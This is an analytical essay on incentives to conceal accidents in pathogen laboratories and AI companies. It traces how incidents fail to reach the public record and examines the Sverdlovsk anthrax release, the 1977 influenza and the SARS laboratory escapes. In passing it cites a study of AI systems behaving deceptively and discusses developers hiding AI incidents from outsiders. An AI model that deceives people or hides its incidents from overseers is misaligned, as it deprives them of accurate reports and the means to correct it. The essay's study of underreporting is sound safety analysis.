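# Incentives to Conceal Accidents in Pathogen Laboratories and AI Companies

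## How an accident reaches the public record, or fails to

An accident in research on dangerous pathogens or in the development of advanced artificial intelligence could hurt people far from where it began. Outsiders can find fairly few serious accidents in either field, but they can't tell from that alone whether few happened or few became public. To find out, they would need to ask who knew about an accident, when they knew, and what they stood to gain or lose by speaking.

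The more exact term for such an accident is "incident", which means an event in which a hazardous organism or an AI system acted or spread outside its intended limits, whether or not anyone was harmed. A near miss is an incident that could have caused serious harm but did not. The visible record is the set of incidents that outsiders can learn about from published sources. For laboratories, *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a count of 309 incidents from 2000 to 2021, with 51 pathogens and eight fatal cases. For AI, the largest public collections draw mostly on news articles. One of them, the AI Incident Database, held 1,460 incidents by mid-2026, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). The downward bias of such figures is the amount by which they understate the true number or severity of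 incidents.

### The argument from past success

A common argument for optimism about AI is that people have managed dangerous technologies before, including pathogen research, so they can probably manage AI too. This argument depends on the visible record. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, made a general version of it in his 2023 essay *The risks of AI are real but manageable*, writing that the best reason for confidence was "that we have done it before". One of his precedents was the car and the seat belts that followed it, as Kelly reported in *Bill Gates says AI risks are real but nothing we can't handle* (2023).

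Genetic engineering is a precedent closer to pathogen research. In the 1970s, American legislators proposed legal controls on recombinant DNA research, which joins genes from different organisms. None became law, and scientists regulated themselves under the guidance of a federal advisory committee, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody had documented a hazard to public health after twenty years and millions of experiments.

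A precedent is stronger evidence when its accidents are hard to hide. Car crashes leave wrecks, injured people and police reports, so the official death toll is close to the real one. A researcher who breathes in a pathogen may leave no trace. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, which tries to catalogue such events, found every earlier list incomplete, partly because the case studies behind those lists rely on self-reporting. If laboratories disclose only some of their incidents, and the main evidence that they are safe is that outsiders know of few disasters, the precedent is weaker than it appears.

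Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that a large epidemic is hard to hide, so the rarity of catastrophes is still informative even if thousands of small incidents went unrecorded. Many hidden but harmless incidents might even suggest that most escapes die out. But people can see an epidemic without knowing that it began in a laboratory. And past escapes may have been harmless largely because of which organisms escaped, so they are weak evidence about a more contagious organism, or about an AI system much more capable than its predecessors. Gates has since become less optimistic about AI, though for other reasons. Fortune (2026) quotes an August 2026 essay in which he wrote that "we need time to prepare" for social, political and economic upheaval.

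### Laboratories, developers and models

A containment laboratory is designed and run to keep organisms from infecting staff or escaping. Many countries grade such laboratories on four biosafety levels. Level 1 covers organisms that rarely make healthy people ill, such as those used in school or undergraduate courses. Level 2 covers common human pathogens of moderate risk. Level 3 covers pathogens that can cause serious or lethal disease through the air, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. Air flows into level 3 rooms, and filters clean the exhaust. Level 4 covers agents like Ebola virus, which staff handle in sealed, air-supplied suits or through sealed cabinets. A biosafety officer oversees the precautions and usually receives the incident reports. A laboratory-acquired infection is one that someone catches through work in a laboratory.

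A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their models increasingly work as agents. A person sets a goal, and the model runs commands, writes programs and uses websites over many steps to reach it. Developers test their models in internal evaluations, often before release. In one common kind, the model gets a hacking exercise inside a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to have no way out, roughly like a containment laboratory. Internal deployment is the developer's own use of a model, for instance to write code or run experiments, and it includes models that the public never gets. Both evaluation and internal deployment can reveal misalignment, behaviour in which an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended.

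Where a model runs affects who can witness an incident. Any user who sees a public chatbot misbehave can save the conversation and post it. When a model misbehaves in an internal evaluation, usually only the developer's staff and perhaps a contractor can witness it, unless the model reaches somebody else's computers and the owner notices.

### Five steps from event to publication

An incident becomes public knowledge in five steps. It happens, someone detects it, someone records it, someone reports it to an authority, and someone publishes it.

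An accident can stay out of the public record because nobody detects it. In a hypothetical case, a technician at a university is spinning tubes of tuberculosis bacteria in a centrifuge when one tube cracks and releases a fine mist. If the crack is a hairline, the technician may miss it, breathe in the bacteria and fall ill two years later, when a doctor attributes the infection to a trip abroad.

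Suppose instead that the technician sees the crack. The experiment is already late, so the technician disinfects the machine, throws the tube away and tells no one, leaving no record. Now suppose a more careful colleague writes the incident in the laboratory's log. The biosafety officer reads the entry, sees that the first test for infection was negative, and concludes that the rules require a report to the health department only when somebody is infected. The officer doesn't report it, and the only record stays inside the laboratory. If the officer does notify the health department, an official may file the notice and publish nothing beyond an annual total. A journalist or researcher counting tuberculosis exposures would find this one only if every person involved had noticed it, written it down and passed it on.

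Information about accidents in real laboratories is lost at much the same stages. Chatham House's *Documenting and reporting laboratory safety and security breaches* describes accidents that staff record in a laboratory ledger, as the rules require, but that are never reported at the national level or shared with other laboratories.

In AI the steps can come in a different order, because software can log an agent's actions automatically. A record may therefore exist before anyone has detected an accident, and a developer can search it later if it has been kept. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that many developers and deployers do not keep interaction logs for long, because of storage costs or privacy policies. Mengesha and colleagues describe a similar sequence of filters for AI incidents and add an important one, attribution, which requires someone to recognise the harm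 as an AI failure. They also note that the biases at successive filters multiply, so moderate losses at each can leave only a small share of incidents in the public record.

Some kinds of AI incident are much more likely to be recorded than others. A database will probably include a shocking chatbot reply to an English-speaking user but miss a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country with little press coverage. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' risk disclosures, acknowledges this dependence on media coverage and a tilt towards large, English-speaking companies. Public counts can also be too high. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the OECD's monitor groups news articles within a four-day window, so later coverage of an incident can be counted as a new one. A rising count may reflect more press attention, more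 use of AI, or more harm per use.

### Undetected, unreported, concealed

An incident can be missing from the public record because nobody noticed it (the detection gap), or because someone inside noticed it but it never reached a regulator or the public (the reporting gap). Concealment, the deliberate choice to keep a known incident from people who would want to know of it, is one cause of the reporting gap. Other causes are forgetfulness, a cumbersome form, a sincere judgement that the event was trivial, and the absence of any rule requiring a report. Chatham House's *The hidden scale of laboratory accidents* (2023) observes that many countries have no reporting requirement. A laboratory in one of those countries that reports nothing may be breaking no rule and hiding nothing.

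Hospitals offer an unusually clear measurement of these losses. The inspector general of the US health department identified 299 cases of harm among 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. Investigators then asked the hospitals about 266 of those cases. According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), the hospitals had missed 49% of them in their own reporting and surveillance systems. The inspector general explains in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) that staff often did not think of an event as harm because their hospital defined harm narrowly. A companion report, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, covers the 94 events that the hospitals did capture. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report only 15 of these to an outside body. Hospitals reported 5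 of those 15 and voluntarily reported 7 of the other 79.

So most of the captured events that stayed inside the hospital did so lawfully, and the figures alone are not evidence that anyone hid anything. The inspector general could measure how many events went unreported only because the office started from its own list of them. No outsider has a comparable list for the world's containment laboratories or for AI companies.

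An undetected accident has no witness to interview, and Manheim (2021), in *Results of a 2020 Survey on Reporting Requirements and Practices*, says that a survey cannot capture one. Investigators have to look for indirect evidence, such as antibodies in a worker's blood, a genetic match between an outbreak and a laboratory strain, or entries in a computer log that nobody had read. *Biological Risks and Laboratory-Acquired Infections* explains that even when an infection is diagnosed, its source is hard to establish if the same organism also circulates outside the laboratory.

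Asking workers about their accidents can reveal how many went unreported. *Evaluation of underreporting occupational accidents among workers who handle laboratory animals* compared accidents described by staff at an institute of Fiocruz, a Brazilian public health foundation, with the official accident forms. Workers described 29 accidents, and 13 of them (44.8%) had no form. The sample is small and includes falls and headbutts from horses, so it measures underreporting more than exposure to pathogens. In AI, *Scheming in the wild* (2026) gathered cases of AI systems behaving deceptively from posts on X. It acknowledges that professional developers often cannot share transcripts for confidentiality reasons, and that nobody can work out the true rate without the developers' internal monitoring data.

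Concealment is the hardest explanation for a missing report to prove, because it takes evidence of what someone knew and intended, such as a memo, an order, a false statement or a participant's testimony. Such evidence tends to surface late, if at all, as it did after the Sverdlovsk anthrax release of 1979. The lack of a report is not enough to establish a cover-up, since it is equally consistent with an incident that nobody noticed or one that no rule required anyone to report.

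### Incentives to stay silent

Manheim surveyed 60 biosafety officers, most of them apparently in the United States, and 49 agreed that significant disincentives kept laboratory workers from reporting accidents. Of those 49, 29 named loss of funding, 25 loss of a job, 25 the difficulty of reporting and 24 social pressure. Workers also have a reason to report, since 49 of the 60 officers agreed that workers understood why reporting mattered for their own safety. One officer guessed that far fewer than 5% of near misses at the institution led to a report, but perhaps more than 95% of those involving a select agent, meaning one on the US list of pathogens and toxins under special federal control. This suggests that the record may be much fuller for the most dangerous organisms than for the rest, though it is one person's estimate. Perhaps 9% of those eligible answered the survey, and the officers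 were describing other people's motives.

Employers can change these incentives. European aviation rules combine mandatory and voluntary reporting, protect people who report from punishment, and require identifying details to be removed. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) presents this system as a model for AI agents.

Institutions have more to protect, including their reputation, grants or investment, position in a lawsuit, and lead over competitors. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that organisations are unsure what liability they take on by documenting and sharing an incident. *Beyond Predictable Paths* adds the fear of exposing intellectual property. Some reasons for holding back are legitimate, such as a patient's privacy, an unfixed security flaw, or an ongoing investigation, but outsiders can seldom check which reason applied. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026)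 borrow the term "dark figure" from criminology, where it refers to crimes that never enter the statistics. They observe that the organisation running an AI agent also controls the record, the labels and the timing of disclosure.

Accidents go unreported partly because of how organisations work, not only because individuals are dishonest. In *Causes of Failures in Intra- and Inter-organizational Risk Information Transmission*, Chernov (2015) studied 45 major disasters, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and found more than 30 recurring causes of failure in the flow of information about risk. Some of the distortion was deliberate and some was unintended. In *Factors That Obstruct the Reporting of Information About Risks*, Chernov, Ayoub and colleagues (2023) trace it mainly to the organisation's internal environment, which gave employees reasons to hide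 risks from colleagues and outsiders. Because the cases come from disasters, they cannot show how often organisations with the same pressures reported honestly and avoided one.

Governments also have reasons to conceal accidents. Military laboratories work in secret, and an accident can reveal what they were working on. If the work violates the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, an honest accident report would admit the violation, and the treaty has no inspectorate that might force such a report. For civilian laboratories, governments fear embarrassment, geopolitical consequences and more intrusive scrutiny, according to Chatham House, and none would want its country on a list of disease "hotspots" linked to leaking laboratories.

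## The Sverdlovsk anthrax release of 1979

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped into the air from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and that remained the official explanation until 1992, when Russian President Boris Yeltsin said that the military had caused the outbreak. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) traced the spores to the facility and described the outbreak as the largest documented outbreak of inhalation anthrax.

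Anthrax is mainly a disease of grazing animals. Its bacterium forms spores that can survive in soil for many years. People catch it through the skin, by eating infected meat or by breathing in spores. Skin infections usually heal, but the other two forms are usually fatal without treatment. For thirteen years, people argued over how the Sverdlovsk victims had been infected. Infected meat would mean a failure of veterinary inspection, whereas inhaled spores would point to Compound 19.

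### The outbreak and its death toll

The first patients fell ill on 4 April. Doctors suspected a blocked intestine in two of them, but surgery did not confirm it. Vladimir Nikiforov, an infectious disease specialist, arrived from Moscow on 6 April and provisionally diagnosed anthrax the next day. Bacterial tests confirmed the diagnosis on 10 April. Soviet physicians gave this chronology to Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-standing campaigner against biological weapons, who reported it in his 1986 memo *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak*. The last known patient fell ill in mid-May. Those who died usually did so about three days after their first symptoms.

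The city's response was large and visible. Medical teams visited patients' homes, gave antibiotics to their households and tested their meat. Clinics vaccinated about 80% of the 59,000 people they considered eligible. Police shot stray dogs, and posters warned against uninspected meat. Fire brigades also washed building exteriors and trees in the district where most patients lived, which would be an unusual precaution if contaminated meat were the source.

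Early press reports put the deaths at about a thousand, and the Soviet physicians later reported 64. Meselson and colleagues counted 66. They started from a list of 68 names that the Russian government had compiled from the records of the KGB, the Soviet security service, to compensate families. They removed three people whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and added one unidentified man. Other evidence supports the list, despite the reasons to distrust a KGB source. The list includes 41 of the 42 people whose autopsies found anthrax, 46 of the 48 whom hospital lists marked as dead, and every legible name that the team matched in the cemetery plot set aside for the victims. Hundreds of unlisted deaths would have left many more unlisted names in those sources, so a toll of around 70 is fairly secure.

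The number of people who fell ill and recovered is much less certain. The team identified 11 survivors, while the Soviet physicians' figures imply 32. The team did not interview residents of Compound 19, where about 5,000 people lived.

### From local secret to official explanation

Doctors in Sverdlovsk detected the outbreak within days. Some local staff also understood its cause. Viktor Romanenko, a public health researcher in the city, recalled that the timing and pattern of the cases showed a single airborne source, and that he and his colleagues considered the meat explanation "utter nonsense". They still spent months seizing and testing meat. KGB agents took the medical records from his office, and the secret police ordered doctors to keep silent, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought*. *Epidemiological indicators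 of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* cites reports that the KGB later destroyed most of the hospital records.

Nobody has established who first proposed the meat explanation. In an interview for Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, Meselson guessed that it came from Compound 19, because its commander was unlikely to have called Moscow and said he had killed dozens of Soviet citizens. If so, the facility may have deceived its own superiors first. Meselson also thinks that Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, eventually learned the truth.

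Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In a 1992 newspaper interview, reproduced in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), he said he had gone to see Andropov after learning of the weapons work. By his account, Andropov telephoned the defence minister and ordered the production facilities scrapped, but the military moved the laboratories to another region. When the interviewer asked why he had kept quiet for so long, he first answered that nobody had asked him. His memoirs are less definite. According to Statecraft, he wrote in them that he had asked Andropov for the cause and never heard back.

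The outbreak itself did not stay secret for long. In October 1979 a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident, and it printed details early in 1980. American analysts then went back to satellite images from spring 1979 and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19. In mid-March 1980 the US embassy in Moscow asked for an explanation. The Soviet government replied within days that anthrax had broken out naturally among livestock and spread to people who ate meat sold in breach of veterinary rules. The state news agency Tass dismissed the American accusations in an article titled "A Germ of Lying".

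Soviet journals then added supporting detail. Two Moscow physicians published an article in May 1980 that described contaminated meat but omitted the number of patients and the deaths. In September a legal journal reported that two people had been convicted of selling meat from sick animals. They may well have been guilty, because sheep and cattle south of the city had caught anthrax. From 1980 onwards, the Soviet government openly acknowledged the outbreak but concealed its cause, and it could use facts to do so.

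### Why competent scientists found the meat story plausible

Foreigners could not go to Sverdlovsk to check the explanation, because it was a restricted military area. Meselson, who had advised the CIA on the outbreak in 1980, tried for years to visit. One promising contact withdrew after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner. Later a health ministry official told Meselson that he had gone to Sverdlovsk on his behalf and that there was nothing to see. In August 1986 the ministry let Meselson meet four physicians in Moscow who had worked on the outbreak. In April 1988 three Soviet physicians presented their account to more than 200 scientists and arms-control specialists in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

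*The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, 1988) describes the physicians' account. They said a meat-processing plant at Aramil, 15 km from the city, had failed to sterilise a 29-ton batch of bone meal and had put it on sale as animal feed on 25 March. Livestock began to fall ill on 29 March, and their owners slaughtered them and sold the meat privately. Of 96 human patients, 17 had the skin form and survived. The other 79 had the intestinal form, and 64 of them died. Nikiforov showed colour autopsy photographs of intestines covered in bleeding lesions. The physicians said they had found no evidence of inhaled anthrax and no cases among military personnel.

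The strongest argument for this account was timing. Everyone infected by a passing cloud of spores inhales them at about the same time, and textbooks gave anthrax an incubation period of about a week at most. Yet new patients had kept appearing for six weeks, which was apparently too long for a single cloud but possible if people were eating infected meat stored in refrigerators. American intelligence analysts believed that spores had escaped from Compound 19, but for the same reason they attributed the later deaths to meat from contaminated cattle. Experiments on monkeys in the 1950s had already shown that spores can survive in the lungs for weeks before causing disease, but the people debating Sverdlovsk had overlooked this work.

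The explanation also fitted what was known about the region and the disease. The physicians told Meselson of 156 known animal outbreaks around Sverdlovsk between 1949 and 1978. Intestinal anthrax, probably from sausage, had killed 27 people in the Soviet city of Yaroslavl in 1927. Symptoms alone could not show whether victims had eaten or inhaled the spores, because the bacterium's toxin spreads through the body and produces much the same illness either way.

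The American case looked weaker than it was. Most of the evidence for it was classified, and the published accounts described an explosion and a thousand deaths. Donald Ellis, an American physicist who worked in Sverdlovsk from mid-April to mid-May 1979, noticed nothing unusual. The US government was also accusing Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge that proved unsubstantiated. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel-winning biologist, wrote after a visit to Moscow in 1986 that the Soviet account was "very likely to be true".

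Meselson told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation, according to Wampler and Blanton. He has since said that he held no strong belief at the time and should have made it clearer that he was only reporting what the physicians had told him. In his 1988 article, however, he went beyond reporting their account. He called it plausible, asked Washington to review its own version, and suggested that more Soviet documents might remove "any remaining reasonable doubt" that the outbreak was natural. But he also kept asking to go to Sverdlovsk, and after going there he published the evidence that proved the Soviet account wrong.

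The scientists' reasoning was mostly sound, but the Soviet side had chosen nearly all the evidence available to them. Romanenko needed no special expertise to reach the right answer in 1979, because he could see where and when people were falling ill. It is unclear how many of the visiting physicians knew that their account was false. Olga Yampolskaya, who treated patients in 1979 and took part in the Moscow meetings, later co-authored the 1994 study. When Americans asked about the purpose of the military facility, Pyotr Burgasov, the deputy health minister who led the response, referred them to the defence ministry.

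### The autopsies and the map

Russian journalists began to publish local doctors' doubts in 1990, as censorship weakened. Yeltsin told President George Bush in February 1992 that the outbreak had come from an accident at a biological warfare installation. In May a newspaper quoted him as saying the KGB had "admitted that our military developments were the cause". Meselson's team reached the city in June. By then the KGB had held the hospital records for thirteen years, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept notes and preserved tissue from the autopsies.

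Their material explained the photographs that had impressed the American audiences. *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak* (Abramova, Grinberg and colleagues, 1993) reported bleeding lesions in the digestive tract in 39 of the 42 victims, but inflammation of the lymph nodes that drain the intestine in only 9. Bacteria that enter through the gut would be expected to inflame those nodes early in most victims. The tissue and lymph nodes between the lungs showed the damage characteristic of inhaled anthrax. The bacteria had entered through the lungs and later reached the intestine through the blood. Nikiforov had told Meselson in 1986 that the inner surface of the lungs was undamaged. He had also mentioned blackened nodes around the lungs, but had not concluded from them that the victims inhaled the bacteria.

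The autopsies showed how the victims caught anthrax, but not where the spores came from. To find out, Meselson and colleagues tried to work out where in the city each victim had been during the first week of April. Jeanne Guillemin, an anthropologist married to Meselson, led interviews with the families and friends of 43 of the dead and with 9 survivors or their relatives. The team knew both the home and workplace of 66 of the 77 patients it studied. It assigned daytime workers to their workplaces, and pensioners, night workers and people on holiday to their homes. This put 57 of the 66 in a strip about 4 km long that ran from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three others worked outside the strip but lived in it, and counting them by their homes raised the total to 60. Counting them this way slightly favours the hypothesis that the spores came from Compound 19, but the pattern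 is striking even without those three.

Five victims lived and worked in other parts of the city and at first seemed not to fit the pattern. Their relatives explained that the men had been attending military reserve classes at Compound 32, an army base next to Compound 19. One diary confirmed that the classes began on the morning of Monday 2 April. The men went home each evening, so they must have been exposed in the daytime on or after that Monday. The first patients fell ill that Wednesday.

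The team then checked the weather records of the city's airport. On 2 April the wind blew along the strip from four in the morning until seven in the evening. It blew from that direction in fewer than 2% of observations for the rest of the month. Six villages where livestock had died of anthrax lay on the same line, the farthest 50 km from Compound 19. The earliest animal deaths that the team could confirm as anthrax occurred on 5 April, although some Soviet documents put the first animal deaths in late March, before any release. It is very hard to see how contaminated meat would produce a narrow line of human and animal cases that matched the wind on a single day, although it could have produced a cluster in one district.

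The chairman of Yeltsin's committee on biological disarmament objected that a leak from Compound 19 should have caused far more cases close to the facility than farther away. But a cloud widens as it travels. In the study's calculations, the dose at the centre of the plume falls by a factor of 40 between 300 metres and 3 km downwind, but the total dose across the plume's width falls only by a factor of 4, because the plume passes over many more people. In 1998 Lieutenant General Valentin Yevstigneyev of the defence ministry claimed that nobody on the base had fallen ill and that an outbreak from a single release would have ended in two or three days. But the compensation list includes five residents of Compound 19, and the monkey experiments account for the long incubation periods.

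### The missing filter, the quantity and the strain

The map shows where and when the spores escaped but not why. The usual explanation is that workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and nobody replaced it before production resumed. Its best-known source is Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of the Soviet biological weapons organisation Biopreparat, who later emigrated to the United States. According to The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*, he was repeating what he had heard from colleagues. He dated the accident to 30 March, but that date can't be right if the reservists caught anthrax from the same release, because their classes had not yet begun.

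Other people have told similar stories. A retired counterintelligence officer said in a 1992 documentary that, according to intercepted telephone calls, a technician had failed to replace a safety filter. A retired general said he had heard from the KGB that someone had started work early in the morning without switching the filters on. These accounts differ on how the filtration failed, and they may all come from the same rumour. Meselson told Statecraft that he did not know whether the filter story was true. The story is plausible, but no published document or first-hand witness confirms it.

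Estimates of how much anthrax escaped range from milligrams to kilograms. Meselson's team based its estimate on deaths at a ceramics factory 2.8 km downwind, where about 2% of the workers in one large building died. The number of spores needed to kill 2% of people depends on how much individuals vary. If they vary as widely as the monkeys in one large experiment, the dose that kills half of those exposed might be 8,000 spores, but nine would be enough to kill the most vulnerable 2%. The release would then have been about 4 billion spores, or a few milligrams. If everyone is equally vulnerable, and the spores are less deadly, as estimated from other monkeys, the release was 150 times larger, or nearly a gram. American military analysts thought even that was far too low, and a 1986 Pentagon report put the figure at up to 10 kg. The amount matters because a gram could have come from a legal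 experiment for defensive purposes, while kilograms would imply weapons production. Because plausible assumptions give such different answers, the calculation cannot show what Compound 19 was doing.

Geneticists also studied the bacterium in tissue that the pathologists had kept. In *PCR analysis of tissue samples from the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax victims*, Jackson, Hugh-Jones and colleagues (1998) examined a stretch of its DNA that has five known versions. Each strain carries only one version, but they found at least four among the victims. Yevstigneyev argued that the mixture was evidence against a military release, asking whether one bomb would contain four strains. But Meselson's team had never proposed a bomb, and a facility that handled several strains could release several at once.

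Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, reconstructed a nearly complete genome of the bacterium from two victims. Only about 1.2% of the DNA they read came from the bacterium, and most was human. They found no mixture of strains in these two people but could not rule one out in the others. The closest relatives of the Sverdlovsk strain were two used in vaccines, one of them Russian. They found no sign of genetic engineering or of selection for drug resistance, which refuted an old Western suspicion that Soviet scientists had modified the organism. Because the strain resembles natural ones, the genome alone would be compatible with an outbreak from infected livestock, so the case against Compound 19 still rests on the map and the autopsies.

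### A treaty to hide from

The Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which permits defensive research. Admitting that anthrax had drifted out of a military compound would have immediately raised questions about why the compound was producing airborne spores, and how many. The Soviet government had an active weapons programme to protect, and after the accident it built a replacement plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that could produce an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. Internal records published by Hoffman (2010) show that top Soviet leaders were still debating how to cover up the programme in the last years of the Cold War.

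Denial also carried fairly little risk. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the United States publicly accused Moscow for years but never lodged the formal complaint that the convention allows. Because the convention provided no inspectors, the Soviet government could refuse visits with little consequence beyond deepening its adversaries' existing distrust.

The treaty may not have been the only motive for the concealment. Managers at Compound 19 said in the early 1990s that they had been developing a vaccine, and the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette still described the purpose of the work as unresolved in 2021. Yeltsin and Alibek both described weapons work, which makes an innocent purpose hard to believe, but the Soviet military might well have hidden a legal project too. Before Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, the state did not publish even ordinary health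 statistics. It also kept secrets from its own officials. When the foreign ministry needed the coordinates of Compound 19 for a declaration under the convention, the defence ministry would not supply them, so a Soviet diplomat got them from Meselson. Many officials could therefore have repeated the meat explanation without knowing that it was false.

The truth came out because the Soviet state, which had been hiding it, collapsed. The new government wanted to compensate the bereaved families, and a member of parliament who had taken up their cause gave Meselson's team the list of the dead. The admission was not final, since Yevstigneyev issued a denial six years later.

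Sverdlovsk is strong evidence that a government can keep the cause of a laboratory accident in dispute for thirteen years, even with dozens dead in a city of 1.2 million and foreign intelligence services watching. It is much weaker evidence of how often this happens. The Soviet government had a secret police force that could seize hospital records, a press it controlled and a treaty violation to hide, and few universities or companies have anything comparable. Investigators were also unusually lucky in their evidence. Inhaled anthrax is so rare that a few dozen cases were clearly abnormal, and because it does not spread from person to person, the victims' locations showed where the spores had gone. A contagious and more familiar disease, such as the influenza that reappeared in 1977, does not leave such evidence of its source.

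## The 1977 influenza and the SARS escapes of 2003 and 2004

In May 1977, laboratories in northern China isolated an influenza virus of the type H1N1, which had vanished from the human population twenty years earlier. By the end of the year it had spread through the Soviet Union, and it soon reached the rest of the world. The Soviet Union was the first country to report it, so people called it the Russian flu. Its genes nearly matched those of strains from about 1950. The most likely explanation is that somebody had kept the virus in a freezer, but nobody has established who kept it or how it got out.

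Investigators had an easier task with severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a coronavirus disease that killed 774 people before the World Health Organization (WHO) announced on 5 July 2003 that human transmission had stopped. Over the next ten months, six people caught the virus in laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing. Doctors recognised four of these infections within weeks, and tests revealed the other two about three months late. The task was easier than in 1977 largely because SARS was no longer spreading between people when the virus escaped, whereas influenza was already common.

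### A virus missing 27 years of change

Virologists name influenza types after two proteins on the virus's surface, haemagglutinin (H) and neuraminidase (N). H1N1 circulated in people for about four decades after the 1918 pandemic. H2N2 replaced it in 1957, and H3N2 replaced H2N2 in 1968. People who had caught H1N1 before 1957 still had some immunity in 1977, so the returning virus mostly infected people under about 26, who had been small children or not yet born when it disappeared. At the United States Air Force Academy in Colorado, 3,280 cadets, or 76%, fell ill within nine days in February 1978. The disease was usually mild. *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate* (Rozo and Gronvall, 2015) cites a death rate of about 5 per 100,000 people, slightly below that of an ordinary influenza season.

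The age pattern showed that H1N1 had been absent, and the virus's genes showed that it had hardly changed in the meantime. Nakajima, Desselberger and Palese published the key genetic comparison in *Nature* in 1978. Burke (2024) explains in *How an accidental virus release triggered 1977's 'Russian flu'* that they used enzymes to cut the viral genome into hundreds of pieces, then separated the pieces by size and electrical charge. Each strain produced its own pattern of spots, and the 1977 virus's pattern was essentially the same as that of human strains from around 1950. Rozo and Gronvall later compared the haemagglutinin protein of the 1977 viruses with that of strains from 1947 to 1957. The closest matches came from Albany, Rome and Missouri between 1948 and 1951, and more than 98% of the protein was identical.

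Influenza viruses change as they spread, because they make frequent errors when they copy their genes. Kilbourne (2006), in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, describes a vaccine made from a 1943 strain that worked for two winters but failed completely against the H1N1 virus of 1947. If the virus could change that much in four years, 27 years of unnoticed infections should have made it very different. The *Summary of a Meeting on the Origin of Pandemic Influenza Viruses*, which reports on a 1982 conference in Beijing, concluded that the 1977 virus "almost certainly underwent no replication for 27 years".

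In theory the virus could have lain dormant in nature. Nakajima and colleagues left open the possibility that it had multiplied in an animal without changing much, or had survived in a frozen reservoir "in nature or elsewhere". Kilbourne saw problems with each natural explanation. Influenza has no known dormant phase in the human body. An animal host was conceivable, but nobody could say which animal, and no other full-blown epidemic in the era of modern virology had begun that way. He called a freezer a "disturbing thought" because it implied "concealed experimentation with live virus, perhaps in a vaccine". He concluded that the answer was not yet known.

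A few researchers have argued that the 1977 virus was preserved in natural ice. A 2006 paper reported influenza virus from Siberian lakes, but critics showed two years later that the strain had come from a laboratory, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. *Persistence of Avian Influenza Viruses in Various Artificially Frozen Environmental Water Types* criticises the leading sceptic for concentrating on finding laboratory errors and not examining whether ice can preserve the virus. The criticism is fair, but survival in ice would be only one of several unlikely steps. A human strain would have had to pass from a patient into ice around 1950, stay frozen through more than twenty summers, thaw, and infect somebody. Virologists around the world, meanwhile, routinely kept extinct strains in freezers.

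### A vaccine trial or a laboratory accident

In 1976, researchers had a new reason to thaw old H1N1 strains. Early that year, an H1N1 virus from pigs infected more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one. On 24 March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, which Kilbourne had campaigned for, and scientists elsewhere began work on H1N1 vaccines. The pig virus never spread beyond the base, but *A Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Pandemic* (Burke and Schleunes, 2024) argues that these preparations led to the 1977 pandemic.

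At a WHO meeting on 7 April 1976, experts urged extreme caution in developing live vaccines from the Fort Dix pig virus, because it might spread to people or animals without immunity. According to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, they wrote the warning because several investigators outside Western Europe were planning such vaccines. The experts foresaw this kind of accident, but the virus that returned in 1977 was an old human strain.

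Rozo and Gronvall consider an accident with a live vaccine or a challenge study the most likely cause. A live vaccine contains a weakened virus, and vaccinated people can pass it on if researchers have not weakened it enough. In a challenge study, researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers to test the vaccine, and the volunteers may then infect others. Rozo and Gronvall point out that almost 40,000 Soviet children took part in live influenza vaccine trials between 1962 and 1973, that an institute in Beijing ran trials in the same period, and that a plant in Odessa mass-produced a live H1N1 vaccine in 1977. Many of the 1977 viruses also could not multiply at higher temperatures, which vaccine developers treat as a sign that they have weakened a virus. This evidence is weakened by the fact that some of the 1977 viruses lacked the trait, and that one of the papers Rozo and Gronvall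 cite concerns influenza viruses that acquired it naturally.

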